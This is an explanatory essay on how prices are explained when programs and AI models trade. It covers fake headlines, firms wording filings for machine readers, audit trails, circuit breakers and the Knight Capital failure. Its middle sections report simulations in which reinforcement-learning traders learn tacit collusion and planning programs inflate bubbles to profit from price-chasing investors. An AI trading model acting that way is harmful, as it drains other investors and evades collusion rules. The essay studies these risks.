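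People certainly spread the error. The television channel CNBC put the claim on screen, and Reuters then published a story based on CNBC's headline and later withdrew it, according to PolitiFact. But these mistakes may have come too late to cause most of the rise. According to The Donut's newsletter *A fake tariff headline sent US stocks on a $2+ trillion ride* (2025), the posts were circulating from about 10:10, CNBC discussed the claim on air at 10:14, and the on-screen banner appeared at 10:18, when prices were already at their peak. If the times are right, prices began to rise about two minutes before most people had seen the posts. Early buyers might have been programs, people who followed the right accounts, or investors buying for another reason.

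To find out who acted first, investigators would need order records that mark which orders a person entered by hand, and the exact time each text reached each firm. News reports contain neither. Still, in both cases everyone knew within half an hour what had moved prices, whereas nobody has established what moved Treasuries in 2014. People could explain the price moves in those two cases because the information behind them was public, even though it was false.

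### Companies that write for machines

If programs read text, its writers have a reason to choose words that the programs will rate favorably. Automated downloads of US companies' annual and quarterly reports rose from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016, according to NBER's *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). In *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) used such downloads to estimate how much of a company's audience consisted of machines, and asked whether companies with more machine readers wrote differently.

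Companies that attract many machine readers may also differ from others in other ways, so the researchers looked for a change in how machines read. In 2011 Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list of words that are negative in financial documents. General dictionaries had worked badly for these documents because they count words such as "liability" as negative even where an accountant would not. Once the list was public, companies could find out which words to avoid.

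The study compares how wording changed after publication at companies with many machine readers and at other companies. In an invented example, listed words fall from 1.8% to 1.5% of the text in the first group and from 1.8% to 1.7% in the second. The estimated effect of machine readers would be the difference between the two falls, 0.2 percentage points. Cao and colleagues found that negative wording fell more at companies with many machine readers. The published version also uses the 2018 release of BERT, a language model, as a second event. In a summary of that version, Cao adds that the pattern is stronger at companies that need outside finance and at those facing less risk of lawsuits, as one would expect if companies were choosing their words deliberately.

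The effect extends to speech. At companies with many machine readers, audio software rated the way people spoke as more positive and excited.

A program that counts negative words will give "Losses widened as demand declined" a bad score if its list contains "losses" and "declined". "Earnings were lower as customers ordered less" contains neither word, though an attentive reader would learn much the same thing from it. The program may therefore buy or sell because of the phrasing, which makes the price harder to explain from the facts in the report. Prices have not necessarily become less accurate. Downloads show that machines collected the reports, but not that anyone traded on them, and investors can improve their programs once companies learn to game them.

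The practice has continued with chatbots. Everything-PR's *The New Rules of AI-Readable Disclosures* (2026) advises companies to draft filings so that chatbots can extract numbers and risks without distorting them, which could also make reports clearer for people. Companies also have less control over what machines can learn about them. *Corporate Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Cao and Chen, 2025) describes AI tools that infer a company's strategy from sources the company may not consider sensitive, such as job advertisements.

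### Central bankers and their audience

Central banks steer markets partly by what they say, but people may take hours to agree on what an announcement means, even when everyone knows it moved the price. The three days since 1998 on which the ten-year yield moved further than on 15 October 2014 all involved central bank announcements. On 18 March 2009, the Federal Reserve said it would buy Treasuries, and the yield moved within a range of 55 basis points and ended the day 47.5 basis points lower. On 9 August 2011, the Fed said for the first time roughly how long it expected to keep interest rates low, and the yield moved within a range of 40 basis points but ended only 7 from where it had started. The U.S. Treasury report also lists a cut in the US government's credit rating among that day's causes.

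The Federal Reserve usually changes only parts of its statement between meetings, so a program can compare the new version with the last one and trade on the difference before a person has finished reading the first sentence. Traders also tend to cancel waiting orders just before scheduled news, as they did before the retail sales figures on 15 October. With fewer orders waiting, the first orders after an announcement can move the price unusually far.

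This matters to officials who watch the market to learn whether investors have understood them. The price in the first second may mostly reflect how programs scored the wording, and the price an hour later is probably a better guide to what investors think. Officials could run drafts through similar programs before publishing, much as companies can with their reports. That might prevent some misreadings, but it could also make officials reluctant to change familiar phrases when economic conditions justify it. Cao and colleagues' evidence comes from companies, which want a good score, whereas a central bank mainly wants to avoid a misleading one.

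### Which explanations have become easier?

Someone who asks why a price moved may want to know which orders moved it, what information prompted those orders, or why a model responded to that information as it did.

Complete records have made it much easier to find the orders behind a price move. Regulators took months to reconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010, largely because they lacked the tools and data, according to the campaign group Better Markets (2026). In 2012 the SEC told the exchanges to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a single record of orders in US-listed shares and options. The exchanges completed the system in 2024. It recorded 154 trillion events that year, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026).

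The audit trail still has gaps. It doesn't cover Treasuries or the E-mini future, where the 2010 crash began, though the futures regulator has its own records. Broker-dealers have had to report their Treasury trades since July 2017, according to the New York Fed's *From the Vault* (2019), but these reports omit the cancelled orders that thin out a market. The SEC has also let the exchanges remove customers' names from the audit trail, and in March 2026 it approved changes that allow data more than three years old to be deleted, according to Markets Media's *SEC Deletes CAT Data Older than Three Years* (2026). Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that in November the SEC proposed to take over the audit trail from the exchanges, and that the public can comment until 25 January 2027.

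The information behind an order has become harder to identify in some cases, because trading programs use inputs that news reports wouldn't mention. Near the start of the 2014 episode, a few firms cancelled a very large number of orders far from the market price. The cancellations briefly slowed the futures exchange's computers, and some trading programs use such delays as inputs. The delay may therefore have influenced trading in US government debt, though the joint report could not establish whether it affected the price.

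How hard it is to explain a trading program's response depends on the program and on who is trying to explain it. The program that sold 75,000 contracts in the 2010 crash followed a rule that fits in one sentence. Its owner could explain what it did, and so could regulators with access to the rule, but at the time other traders could only guess. Even a program's owner may not understand a strategy that the program has learned from data.

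Explanations of human trading were never as good as they sounded. When investors and dealers discussed 15 October afterwards, they mentioned weak growth in Europe, the gloomy tone of an international meeting the previous weekend, and Ebola. These worries were real, but all were at least several days old by 9:33 that morning. Some also suspected that dealers had bought Treasuries to hedge bets on low volatility, but according to the joint report, there was little data to check such claims. As noted earlier, large daily moves in share prices often had no clear cause in the news even before programs dominated trading.

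When a person explains why they bought Treasuries at 9:35, nobody can test the explanation, even if it is sincere. If a program made the trade, the firm can run it again on the same data and see whether it buys, as long as the firm has kept the program and the data.

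## What changes when traders are learning systems and language models?

Rerunning a trading program explains little if nobody wrote the rule it follows. Someone chose the rule for the fund's selling program in the 2010 Flash Crash, but a program that uses reinforcement learning starts only with a goal, usually profit. It tries different trades, records the results and gradually settles on whatever has paid best.

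A large language model (LLM), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns mainly from text. An investor can ask it whether a headline is good news for a company, or connect it to a brokerage account and let it trade.

A learned rule can differ from the one its owner wanted. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026) gives the example of a system that learns to trade during decades of falling interest rates. It may learn only to hold long-term bonds, which gain value when rates fall. Its results would look excellent until rates rose. If someone had written down the rule "always hold long-term bonds", any colleague could have spotted the problem.

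### What firms use now

In late 2026, most AI in trading seems to assist people or carry out their decisions. *Agentic traders ‘a long way off,’ say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that traders expect to stay in work for a while because AI agents might go rogue and because relationships matter in their job, though traders have an obvious interest in thinking so. In *AI Expands Scope of Buy-Side Trading* (Lyudvig, 2026), a deputy investment chief at the asset manager Acadian describes AI that executes trades under human oversight. AI-driven investing doesn't yet make up a major share of the market, according to *The downside of AI for investment analysis* (Klement, 2026). These are impressions from the industry rather than a count.

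Some systems already act with less supervision. Many high-frequency firms use machine learning, including reinforcement learning, according to Simonian's *The Algorithmic Market Hypothesis* (2026), a report for the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers. The SEC has also approved a Nasdaq order type that relies on reinforcement learning (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, 2025). Small investors may get autonomous traders before most institutions do. In May 2026 the US broker Robinhood announced that customers could automate trading by connecting their own AI agents to their accounts, according to *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026).

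### Two programs that learn to hold back

Dou and colleagues simulated a market to study what happens when several learning programs trade against one another. Two speculators know what an asset is worth, while the market maker sees only the total of everyone's orders, including those from "noise traders", who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to value.

Suppose both speculators know that a share trading at $50 is worth $60. Every million shares they buy raises the price by $1, and everyone pays the final price. If they compete, each keeps buying until another share would no longer add to its own profit. If they formed a cartel, they would buy less and pay less:

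| | Each buys | Final price | Each earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 3.33 million | $56.67 | $11.1 million |
| Learning programs (approximate) | 2.92 million | $55.83 | $12.2 million |
| Cartel | 2.50 million | $55.00 | $12.5 million |

The middle row applies one of Dou and colleagues' results to this example. In a market with little noise, their programs captured about 75% of the extra profit available to a cartel, earning about 10% more than they would have under competition. In the example, the price ends up further from $60, so it reveals less of what the speculators know.

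The programs start out knowing nothing about any of this. Each keeps a table with an estimate *Q* of the long-run profit from every order size *x* in every situation *s*. The situation consists of the asset's current value and the previous period's value and price. After each trade, the program updates one entry:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,x) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,x) + \alpha\left[\text{profit} + 0.95\,\max_{x'} Q(s',x')\right]$$

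Here *s′* is the next situation, and *α* is the weight on the latest experience, set to 1% in the main simulations. The program mostly chooses at random at first, then increasingly picks the order with the highest estimate. Dou and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times, continuing each run until the programs' preferred choices had stayed the same for a million periods in a row.

They found two ways in which the programs came to hold back. The first occurs when there is little noise, so last period's price is a good guide to how much the other program traded. The programs learn to place small orders after a moderate price and large ones after an extreme price. When the researchers forced one program to place a larger order for a single period, it made more money at the other's expense. In the next period both traded aggressively and did badly, and then they held back again. A program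 that places a larger order therefore loses more later than it gains at first.

Neither program has a concept of a rival or a threat. While they trade at random, they estimate that large orders are best. Once both mostly place large orders, prices are extreme and profits low. The programs then learn that a large order after a moderate price leads to this unprofitable situation, and their estimate for that order falls below the estimate for a smaller one. When Dou and colleagues removed the previous price from the programs' inputs, the extra profit disappeared.

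When there is a lot of noise, the programs place smaller orders because they learn badly. Suppose a program correctly estimates that a large order earns 6 on average and a small one earns 5. Ignoring future profits, one unlucky loss of 100 lowers the large order's estimate to 0.99 × 6 − 0.01 × 100, or 4.94. The program now ranks the small order higher and rarely tries the large one again, so the mistake persists. A lucky gain of 100 would have made the estimate too high, but the program would have kept placing large orders, and their results would have brought the estimate back toward 6. Large orders suffer more from this problem because their profits vary more. Since both programs make the same mistake, each profits from the other's smaller orders.

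Dou and colleagues call these two routes "artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity". Both make the market less liquid and prices less informative. The extra profit comes mainly from investors who give little attention to information in the low-noise case, and from noise traders in the high-noise case.

### Would this happen in a real market?

The columnist Aaron Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because the Wharton paper says there is no agreement, communication or intent. He has a point, but the behaviour harms prices whatever it is called. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, worries about the lack of agreement because regulators investigating collusion look for evidence of communication or intent, and here they would find none.

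A more serious difficulty is how long the programs take to learn. Depending on the experiment, they needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. If a period lasted one second, that would be about three to 8,500 years of US trading days. Yang (2025), in a discussion also titled *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, asks whether anyone trains a trading program for that long in practice, and whether there are enough observations when market conditions keep changing. A firm could first train its program in a simulated market, but the program would then learn to deal with simulated rivals.

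Goldstein thinks results from simulated AI traders should carry over better than laboratory results with people, because being in a laboratory doesn't change how a program behaves. That is true of the program, but the simulated market differs from a real one. The simulated speculators are given the asset's exact value, which nobody in a real market has. They also face the same rival in every period, and no newcomer arrives to take advantage of their caution. In Dou and colleagues' own theory, collusion weakens as the number of speculators rises.

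The two programs were also identical, including in how much weight they gave new experience. Dou and colleagues say this similarity helps collusion but isn't necessary. They argue that firms would avoid switching to a better algorithm because rivals would follow and everyone's profits would fall. But they seem to assume the restraint they are trying to explain, since trading firms have spent heavily for years to get ahead of one another.

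So learning programs can hold back without an agreement, but it is unclear whether they do in any real market. Goldstein says researchers can't check because they have no data on which traders use which algorithms.

### Programs that plan ahead

In newer work, Dou, Goldstein and Ji let the programs plan by estimating how today's trades will affect later prices. They also added investors who buy because prices have been rising. Dou (2026) reports in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* that the speculators learn to create a bubble together and then sell out of it.

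Suppose a share's value rises from $50 to $52, and every million shares bought or sold moves the price by $2. The speculators could buy a million shares, which would take the price to $52, and make $1 million. The planning speculators keep going:

| Step | Shares | Price moves from | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speculators buy | 1 million | $50 to $52 | $51 |
| Speculators keep buying | 1 million | $52 to $54 | $53 |
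| Price-chasers buy | 1 million | $54 to $56 | $55 |
| Speculators sell | 2 million | $56 to $52 | $54 |

The speculators now make $4 million. The extra $3 million comes from the price-chasers, who paid an average of $55 for shares worth $52. The price ends at the right level, but only after a period when the speculators knew it was much too high.

Such a scheme should be hard to coordinate. At $56 every speculator wants to sell before the others. If one of them refuses to join at the start, no bubble forms, so the others have few ways to punish it. According to Dou, the programs overcame both problems without communicating, using a more elaborate version of the rule that tied aggressive trading to extreme prices. They created bubbles when price-chasing was strong. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (October 2026) presents this as manipulation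 of the price-chasers.

Traders can profit from price-chasing investors without AI. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) cites an older model by De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann in which rational speculators amplify these investors' trades, and derives a similar result for learning agents. The planning simulations add the finding that programs can discover a coordinated version of this strategy by themselves. The victims could also be machines, such as trend-following funds. How long the scheme would last depends on how long investors keep chasing prices after losing money by doing so.

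### Language models that read headlines

LLMs differ in that they can work out what a piece of news means for a company. In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (2023, updated 2025), Lopez-Lira and Tang gave GPT-4, then the model behind ChatGPT, news headlines about 4,123 US companies. They asked it whether each headline was good, bad or neutral for the company's share price. The headlines dated from October 2021 to May 2024, after the model's training data ended, so it couldn't have memorised what happened next.

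GPT-4 correctly identified the direction of the first price reaction for its chosen shares as a group on about 90% of days. Nobody could have profited from this, because prices had already moved before anyone could trade. But prices tended to drift further in the same direction over the next day or two, especially for small companies and after bad news. Buying shares with good news and selling short those with bad news earned an average of 0.34% a day before trading costs.

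That adds up to more than 80% a year before trading costs. If the strategy replaces its whole portfolio every day, it has to open and close both the purchases and the short sales, and an average cost of 0.085% for each of those four trades would wipe out the gain. Lopez-Lira and Tang say that only traders with very low costs, such as market makers, could exploit the pattern.

The strategy also became less profitable over time. The usual measure is the Sharpe ratio, which divides the average return by its volatility:

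| Period | Sharpe ratio (annualised) |
|---|---|
| October–December 2021 | 6.54 |
| 2022 | 3.68 |
| 2023 | 2.33 |
| January–May 2024 | 1.22 |

Lopez-Lira and Tang call this suggestive evidence that LLMs are making prices more efficient. If more investors understand a headline immediately, less of the price change remains for the next day. The timing only partly fits, because ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022 and its users can't have caused the large drop between 2021 and 2022. The later declines fit better, though other traders may also have become faster at reading news.

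The effect of LLMs on prices probably depends on how investors use them. In *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance*, Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared two websites where people discuss shares. On Seeking Alpha, which publishes investment analysis, using AI to write posts was associated with better-informed trading by small investors. On the forum WallStreetBets, AI-assisted posts tended to be emotional and were followed by higher volatility. These findings are only associations, and the two sites attract very different people.

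### Can people read a price that a model made?

Unlike a table of *Q* values, an LLM can give a reason for its assessment of a headline. But Brunnermeier warns that this reason is just another output of the model and may not describe the computation that produced the assessment. The firm can test the reason by changing the headline and checking whether the assessment changes as the reason implies.

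Brunnermeier is more concerned about what happens when many such models trade. If a share price falls, an investor who knows roughly how others think can guess that they have seen bad news about the company. If models that nobody understands caused the fall, the investor can't infer the news from the price. Brunnermeier describes this as an extreme scenario to prepare for, and thinks AI's advantages for finance probably outweigh the risks.

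People can often use a price without knowing how information got into it, as in Hayek's example of tin. Economists can likewise measure whether share prices predict earnings without knowing who traded, but the measurement is useful only while that relationship stays stable. Brunnermeier argues that models' behaviour shifts with retraining and new instructions, so an estimate from last year could mislead.

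### The Algorithmic Market Hypothesis

Simonian asks what prices would reflect if models did most of the trading. In the standard theory, a price equals the best estimate of value given all available information. But a language model that reads company reports and a model that studies price patterns use different information, so they can produce different estimates of the same share's value. He proposes instead that "current prices reflect the dominant algorithmic interpretation of information".

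That interpretation could be wrong for reasons unrelated to the company. Models make it easy to search for patterns, many of which are accidental. If an investor tests 10,000 useless signals at the usual 5% threshold, about 500 will look significant by chance. When several funds find the same false pattern, their trades push prices in the predicted direction, and for a while the pattern seems to work.

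Simonian describes a possible progression:

- **Level 0:** prices reflect economic reality.
- **Level 1:** prices reflect patterns in economic data.
- **Level 2:** prices reflect patterns in the predictions of everyone's models.
- **Level 3:** prices reflect how models detect patterns in other models.

Simonian writes that at Level 3, which he presents as a hypothetical future, prices would lose all connection to the economy. The idea is old, and he quotes Keynes, who in 1936 described investors trying to guess what average opinion expects average opinion to be.

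His example of Level 3 is a drug company whose share price moves because one model has detected that another is usually overconfident about biotech companies' earnings calls. But if the overconfident model pays too much for the shares, the first can profit by selling them, which pushes the price back towards value. Predicting other models drives prices away from value only when the profitable trade is to trade ahead of their mistakes and make them bigger, as the planning speculators did. A chain of models that predict one another can still carry news about the company, as long as a model at the start reads the drug trial's results.

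### What would pull prices back?

Simonian himself calls the separation between price and value "bounded rather than absorbing". The wider the gap, the more a trader can gain by betting that it will close, and companies eventually pay out cash, get taken over or shut down.

Cash payments alone can be a weak pull. *Machine Spirits* (2026) describes a laboratory market for LLM traders in which an asset pays an average of 3 per period and the interest rate is 5%. Its value is therefore 3/0.05, or 60. The traders forecast the next price, and today's price follows from their average forecast:

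$$p_t = \frac{\text{average forecast} + 3}{1.05}$$

The price is 60 if everyone expects 60, and 98.1 if everyone expects 100. If traders always expect the last price they saw, the gap between price and value shrinks by only about 5% per period and takes around 14 periods to halve. If they expect the gap to widen by more than 5% each period, it widens.

The pull toward fair value is stronger when a share is too cheap. Suppose a company can pay $5 a share every year, which makes each share worth $100 at the same 5% interest rate. If trading by models pushes the price down to $50, a buyer earns 10% a year without ever having to sell. A rival could offer $70 a share for the whole company and still pay less than it is worth. Neither buyer needs the models to value the shares more highly later, though both need money, and a takeover also needs shareholders who are willing to sell.

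If the price is $200 instead, nobody can force it down in this way. Someone who sells the share short has to pay its lender the $5 a year, and can run out of money if the price rises further before it falls. The company can help bring the price down by selling new shares at the inflated price, but it may not want to. Traders have even less to base a price on if the company won't pay out anything for a decade. Prices therefore seem very unlikely to lose all connection to value, but shares could plausibly stay far too expensive for years, as they sometimes did when people set the prices.

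### When many investors use the same model

Prices can be better than any one investor's judgment because individual mistakes partly cancel out. Suppose each of *N* investors misjudges a share's value by a typical amount *σ*, and any two investors' errors have a correlation of *ρ*. The typical error of their average estimate is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N}}$$

With 100 investors who are each typically wrong by 10%, the average is wrong by 1% if their errors are independent. If they all rely on similar models and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is wrong by 7.1%. Adding more investors barely helps, because averaging doesn't remove the error they share.

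Simonian says leading institutions increasingly rely on similar models. He cites the European Central Bank, the international body of securities regulators, and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally. All three have warned that models could trade in the same direction at once and worsen shocks. He considers the volatility after the US tariff announcements of early 2025 consistent with this danger, but that is weak evidence, because investors with different models would also have sold on news of higher tariffs.

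Traders that use the same type of AI can still act differently. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) describes a study in which AI investors decided whether to pull their money out early. Programs that learned by trial and error tended to act together, and often made the mistake of all pulling out. LLMs made steadier decisions, closer to what economic theory recommends, but were less predictable as a group. Funds that use the same LLM can also give it different data and instructions, or overrule it.

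Investors who use different models will still trade alike when they all correctly understand the same news. Correlated trading by itself is therefore weak evidence of shared errors. Regulators would also need to know which models firms use and how much those models influence the firms' trades.

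## Do trading halts, kill switches and speed bumps give people control?

People can stop or slow a trading program without understanding it. Exchanges halt trading when prices fall far enough, firms can cut off their own programs, and some trading venues deliberately delay orders. But most of these tools have to act before anyone could decide to use them, so much of people's control comes from writing the rules in advance.

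### How US circuit breakers work

A circuit breaker is a rule that pauses trading when a price moves beyond a set limit. US exchanges introduced theirs in 1988, after the Dow Jones index fell by 22.6% in one day in October 1987. The current rules compare the S&P 500 with its previous close:

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
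| 13% | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 20% | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

A computer checks the index every second. When the index falls below a threshold, all the exchanges stop trading shares and share options. Nobody has to approve the halt, and it applies regardless of why prices fell.

People do revise the thresholds, usually after a bad day in the market. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges wrote with advice from large trading firms, recounts the changes. The first halt came in October 1997, when the Dow was down 4.5%. The industry decided that this fall was too small to justify a halt, and the exchanges raised the thresholds to 10%, 20% and 30%. The Dow fell by about 9% in the 2010 Flash Crash without triggering a halt, so the exchanges chose the present levels in 2012. The New York Stock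 Exchange later proposed new rules for testing the system, and the SEC (2022) asked for comments because the proposal included no ongoing check on whether the design was still appropriate.

Individual shares have their own limits, also introduced after the Flash Crash, which Gerig and Murphy (2016) describe in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*. For large companies' shares and heavily traded funds, the limits are normally 5% above and below a reference price, which follows the average price over the last five minutes. For most other shares they are 10%. If the reference price of a large company's share is $100, nobody can sell it below $95. If the lowest offer stays at $95 for more than 15 seconds, trading pauses for at least five minutes. Because the reference price moves, a share can fall a long way without a pause if it falls slowly.

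In 2015 these limits were twice as wide just after the opening and just before the close. The exchanges ended the doubling for some shares in February 2020.

### The morning of 24 August 2015

US share prices fell sharply when the market opened on 24 August 2015. The limits on individual securities triggered 1,278 halts that day, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these, 1,058 were in exchange-traded funds (ETFs) and similar products. Gerig and Murphy found that ETFs with the largest jumps in trading volume were seven times as likely to pause as those with the smallest, and that ETFs that lost the most waiting orders were five times as likely to pause as those that lost the fewest.

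Traders normally keep an ETF's price close to the value of the shares it owns by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. This is much harder when they can't tell what the shares are worth. The New York Stock Exchange opens trading partly by hand on volatile days, and by 9:35 it had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 companies. Shares in the rest could still trade elsewhere, but without the main exchange's opening price as a guide. The slow opening can't fully explain the ETFs' volatility, because an ETF that tracks large Nasdaq companies was also extremely volatile, and all Nasdaq shares opened on time.

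The delay also affected the market-wide circuit breaker. The official S&P 500 uses prices from each company's main exchange, so it still included Friday's closing prices for shares that hadn't opened there. If half of an index has fallen by 8% and the other half still shows Friday's prices, the index appears to have fallen by only 4%. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reprints a summary by SEC staff, reports that the official index fell by 5.2%, while shares in the largest ETF that tracks it fell by 8% in actual trading. The official index therefore didn't reach the 7% fall needed to trigger the circuit breaker.

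A halt might not have helped much, since that ETF was back above its opening price by 9:40. But an automatic rule acts on whatever number it receives, and in this case the number was wrong because people on one exchange had been cautious.

### Four halts in March 2020

The market-wide breaker stopped trading four times as COVID-19 spread:

| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
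| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. All S&P 500 shares were trading again within 15 minutes after each halt ended, and quotes then changed less from second to second. The WFE, the international industry body for exchanges, also presented its research as evidence that the halts were effective.

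Both bodies represent the exchanges that run the breakers. The comparison with conditions before the halts is also weak, because three of the four halts began within six minutes of the opening, when prices are usually most volatile, and prices would probably have settled somewhat anyway. In *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Vereckey reports that Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, sees no obvious sign that the market had stopped working before the halts and thinks it would probably have been fine without them.

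People carried out one part of the process. On each of the four days, the New York Stock Exchange started a conference call before the index had fallen 7%. Staff at the Chicago exchange that trades the E-mini future learned of the halt on the call and stopped E-mini trading by hand about a minute after the index crossed the threshold. About 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime. The delay did no obvious damage, but a minute is long compared with the worst part of the Flash Crash, which lasted fifteen seconds.

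### Why a nearby limit can speed up selling

An investor who expects a halt has a reason to sell before it starts. Suppose a fund is willing to lose at most $10 million before it can next trade. While the market is open, it can sell within a minute, and it thinks prices could fall by 1% in that time, so it can hold up to $1 billion of shares. If trading is about to stop for 15 minutes, it thinks prices could be 4% lower when the market reopens, so it can hold only $250 million going into the halt.

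A trading halt can encourage selling as the market gets close to triggering it, which traders call the magnet effect. Suppose a fund holds $400 million of shares and trading halts when the index is down 7%. When the index is down 3%, the halt gives the fund no reason to sell. At 6%, the fund has a reason to sell $150 million of its shares before trading stops. Its sales push the index closer to 7%, which gives other funds the same reason to sell.

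*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market in which investors are less willing to hold shares during a halt because they can't respond to news, so the price has to drop until someone will hold them. As the price nears the threshold for a halt, trading and volatility rise, and further falls become more likely. The researchers found the same pattern in trading of E-mini futures from 2013 to 2020.

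It is hard to tell how much of that pattern the breaker caused, because an index near the 7% threshold has already fallen by almost 7%, and large falls tend to make markets volatile whether or not a threshold is nearby.

The MWCB Working Group found no magnet effect, in which traders sell faster as a halt approaches, at the 7% or 13% thresholds. It noted that the index kept falling after the March 2020 halts, and that on 11 March it fell by 6.07% and then turned around. The turnaround is slight evidence against a magnet effect, but the falls after the halts are not, because the theory concerns how fast people sell before a halt. On three of the four days with halts, trading lasted only minutes, or a single second, before the halt, which left little time to observe the effect.

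The best-known evidence for the magnet effect comes from China, which in January 2016 introduced a breaker that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after 7%. The breaker stopped trading on 4 and 7 January, two of its first four days, and the authorities quickly withdrew it. An advisory committee to the SEC later cited evidence that selling had intensified as the market approached 7%, because traders wanted to sell before it closed. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts delayed price discovery and failed to stabilise the market.

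US exchanges had made a similar mistake in 1997. After the first halt that October, a further 200-point fall in the Dow would close the market for the day, and that fall came within 24 minutes of reopening. The industry later suspected that setting the two thresholds so close together had encouraged people to sell.

Chen recommends wider limits in markets that are normally more volatile, such as China's. He also thinks regulators should look for direct signs of disorderly trading instead of relying on the size of the fall. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* similarly concludes, in theory, that a halt triggered by volatility attracts prices less than one triggered by a price level.

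### What people can do during a pause

A pause can help by giving people time to think or by giving new orders time to arrive. In the Flash Crash, the E-mini steadied after a five-second pause. That is too short for anyone to reassess the US economy, so the pause probably worked by letting orders build up. A fifteen-minute pause is long enough for a person to check whether a price is an error, find cash or call a client, but in March 2020 it wasn't long enough to learn what a pandemic would do to company profits.

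A pause seems most useful when something has gone wrong with trading itself. If prices are falling because of real news, a pause mostly delays the fall. It also can't make traders return to the market. The British Government Office for Science's *The Future of Computer Trading in Financial Markets* (2012) notes that high-frequency traders provide most market making in shares and futures but have no duty to do so when markets are under stress.

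A halt can still help people who don't own the halted share. In *Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange*, Brugler and Linton (2014) found that halts help stop poor trading conditions from spreading to other shares when the market is falling, though halts may not improve later trading in the halted share.

These protections are weaker outside normal hours. The US market-wide breaker only starts tracking the S&P 500 at 9:30 a.m. The E-mini also trades overnight, and since October 2020 its exchange has limited falls in those hours to 7%. The trading firm Optiver argues in *Market-wide circuit breakers* that futures and shares need coordinated halts outside normal hours too. Weaker protection matters more as exchanges move towards trading almost around the clock. In November 2024 the SEC approved a new exchange, 24X, that planned to trade for 23 hours a day on weekdays. Overnight, there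 are usually fewer orders waiting and fewer people at their desks to notice a mistake.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Circuit breakers stop everyone from trading, but sometimes the trouble comes from one firm. In 2012 Knight Capital handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges, still contained code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That code stopped based on a count of the shares bought or sold. In 2005 Knight moved the part that did the counting and never tested the code again.

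In late July 2012 Knight installed a new version of the program on eight servers, but a technician missed one. The new version also reused a setting that had once switched on the old code. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened on 1 August:

| Time | Events |
|---|---|
| 8:01 a.m. | An internal system starts sending staff emails that mention the old code. It sends 97 before the market opens, and nobody acts on them. |
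| 9:30 a.m. | The market opens. Seven servers work properly. The eighth runs the old code and keeps sending orders after customers' orders have been filled. |
| Soon after 9:30 | Senior staff notice a large position building up in an account that holds unmatched trades. They can't quickly tell where it is coming from. |
| During the next 45 minutes | Staff try to fix the problem while the program is still trading. They remove the new code from the seven working servers, which then start running the old code too. |
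| About 10:15 a.m. | Knight stops sending the orders. |

The program had made four million trades in 154 stocks while filling 212 small customer orders. Knight now owned about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold short another $3.15 billion. Knight lost over $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the program ran. Other investors also traded at distorted prices. The prices of 37 of the stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading in them.

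Someone has to decide to use a kill switch. Knight's staff could have disconnected the program at any time in the 45 minutes they had, which is much longer than anyone had in an ultrafast event. But they didn't know what was wrong, and the firm had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect first and investigate later.

### Limits that act before an order leaves the firm

An automatic limit could have stopped the program almost at once. The account where the unwanted positions built up had a $2 million limit, and at their average rate of growth they would have reached it in under a second. But Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block orders.

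The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, already required brokers to have such controls. The controls must block orders that would exceed limits on the firm's capital or a customer's credit, orders with an unreasonable price or size, and orders that appear to be duplicates. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. Knight's chief executive had signed a wrongly worded certificate in March 2012. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) describes as its first enforcement action under the rule.

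Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to produce real quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that fault without asking whether other programs could send mistaken orders. A rule requiring controls is therefore not enough if nobody checks that they cover every program.

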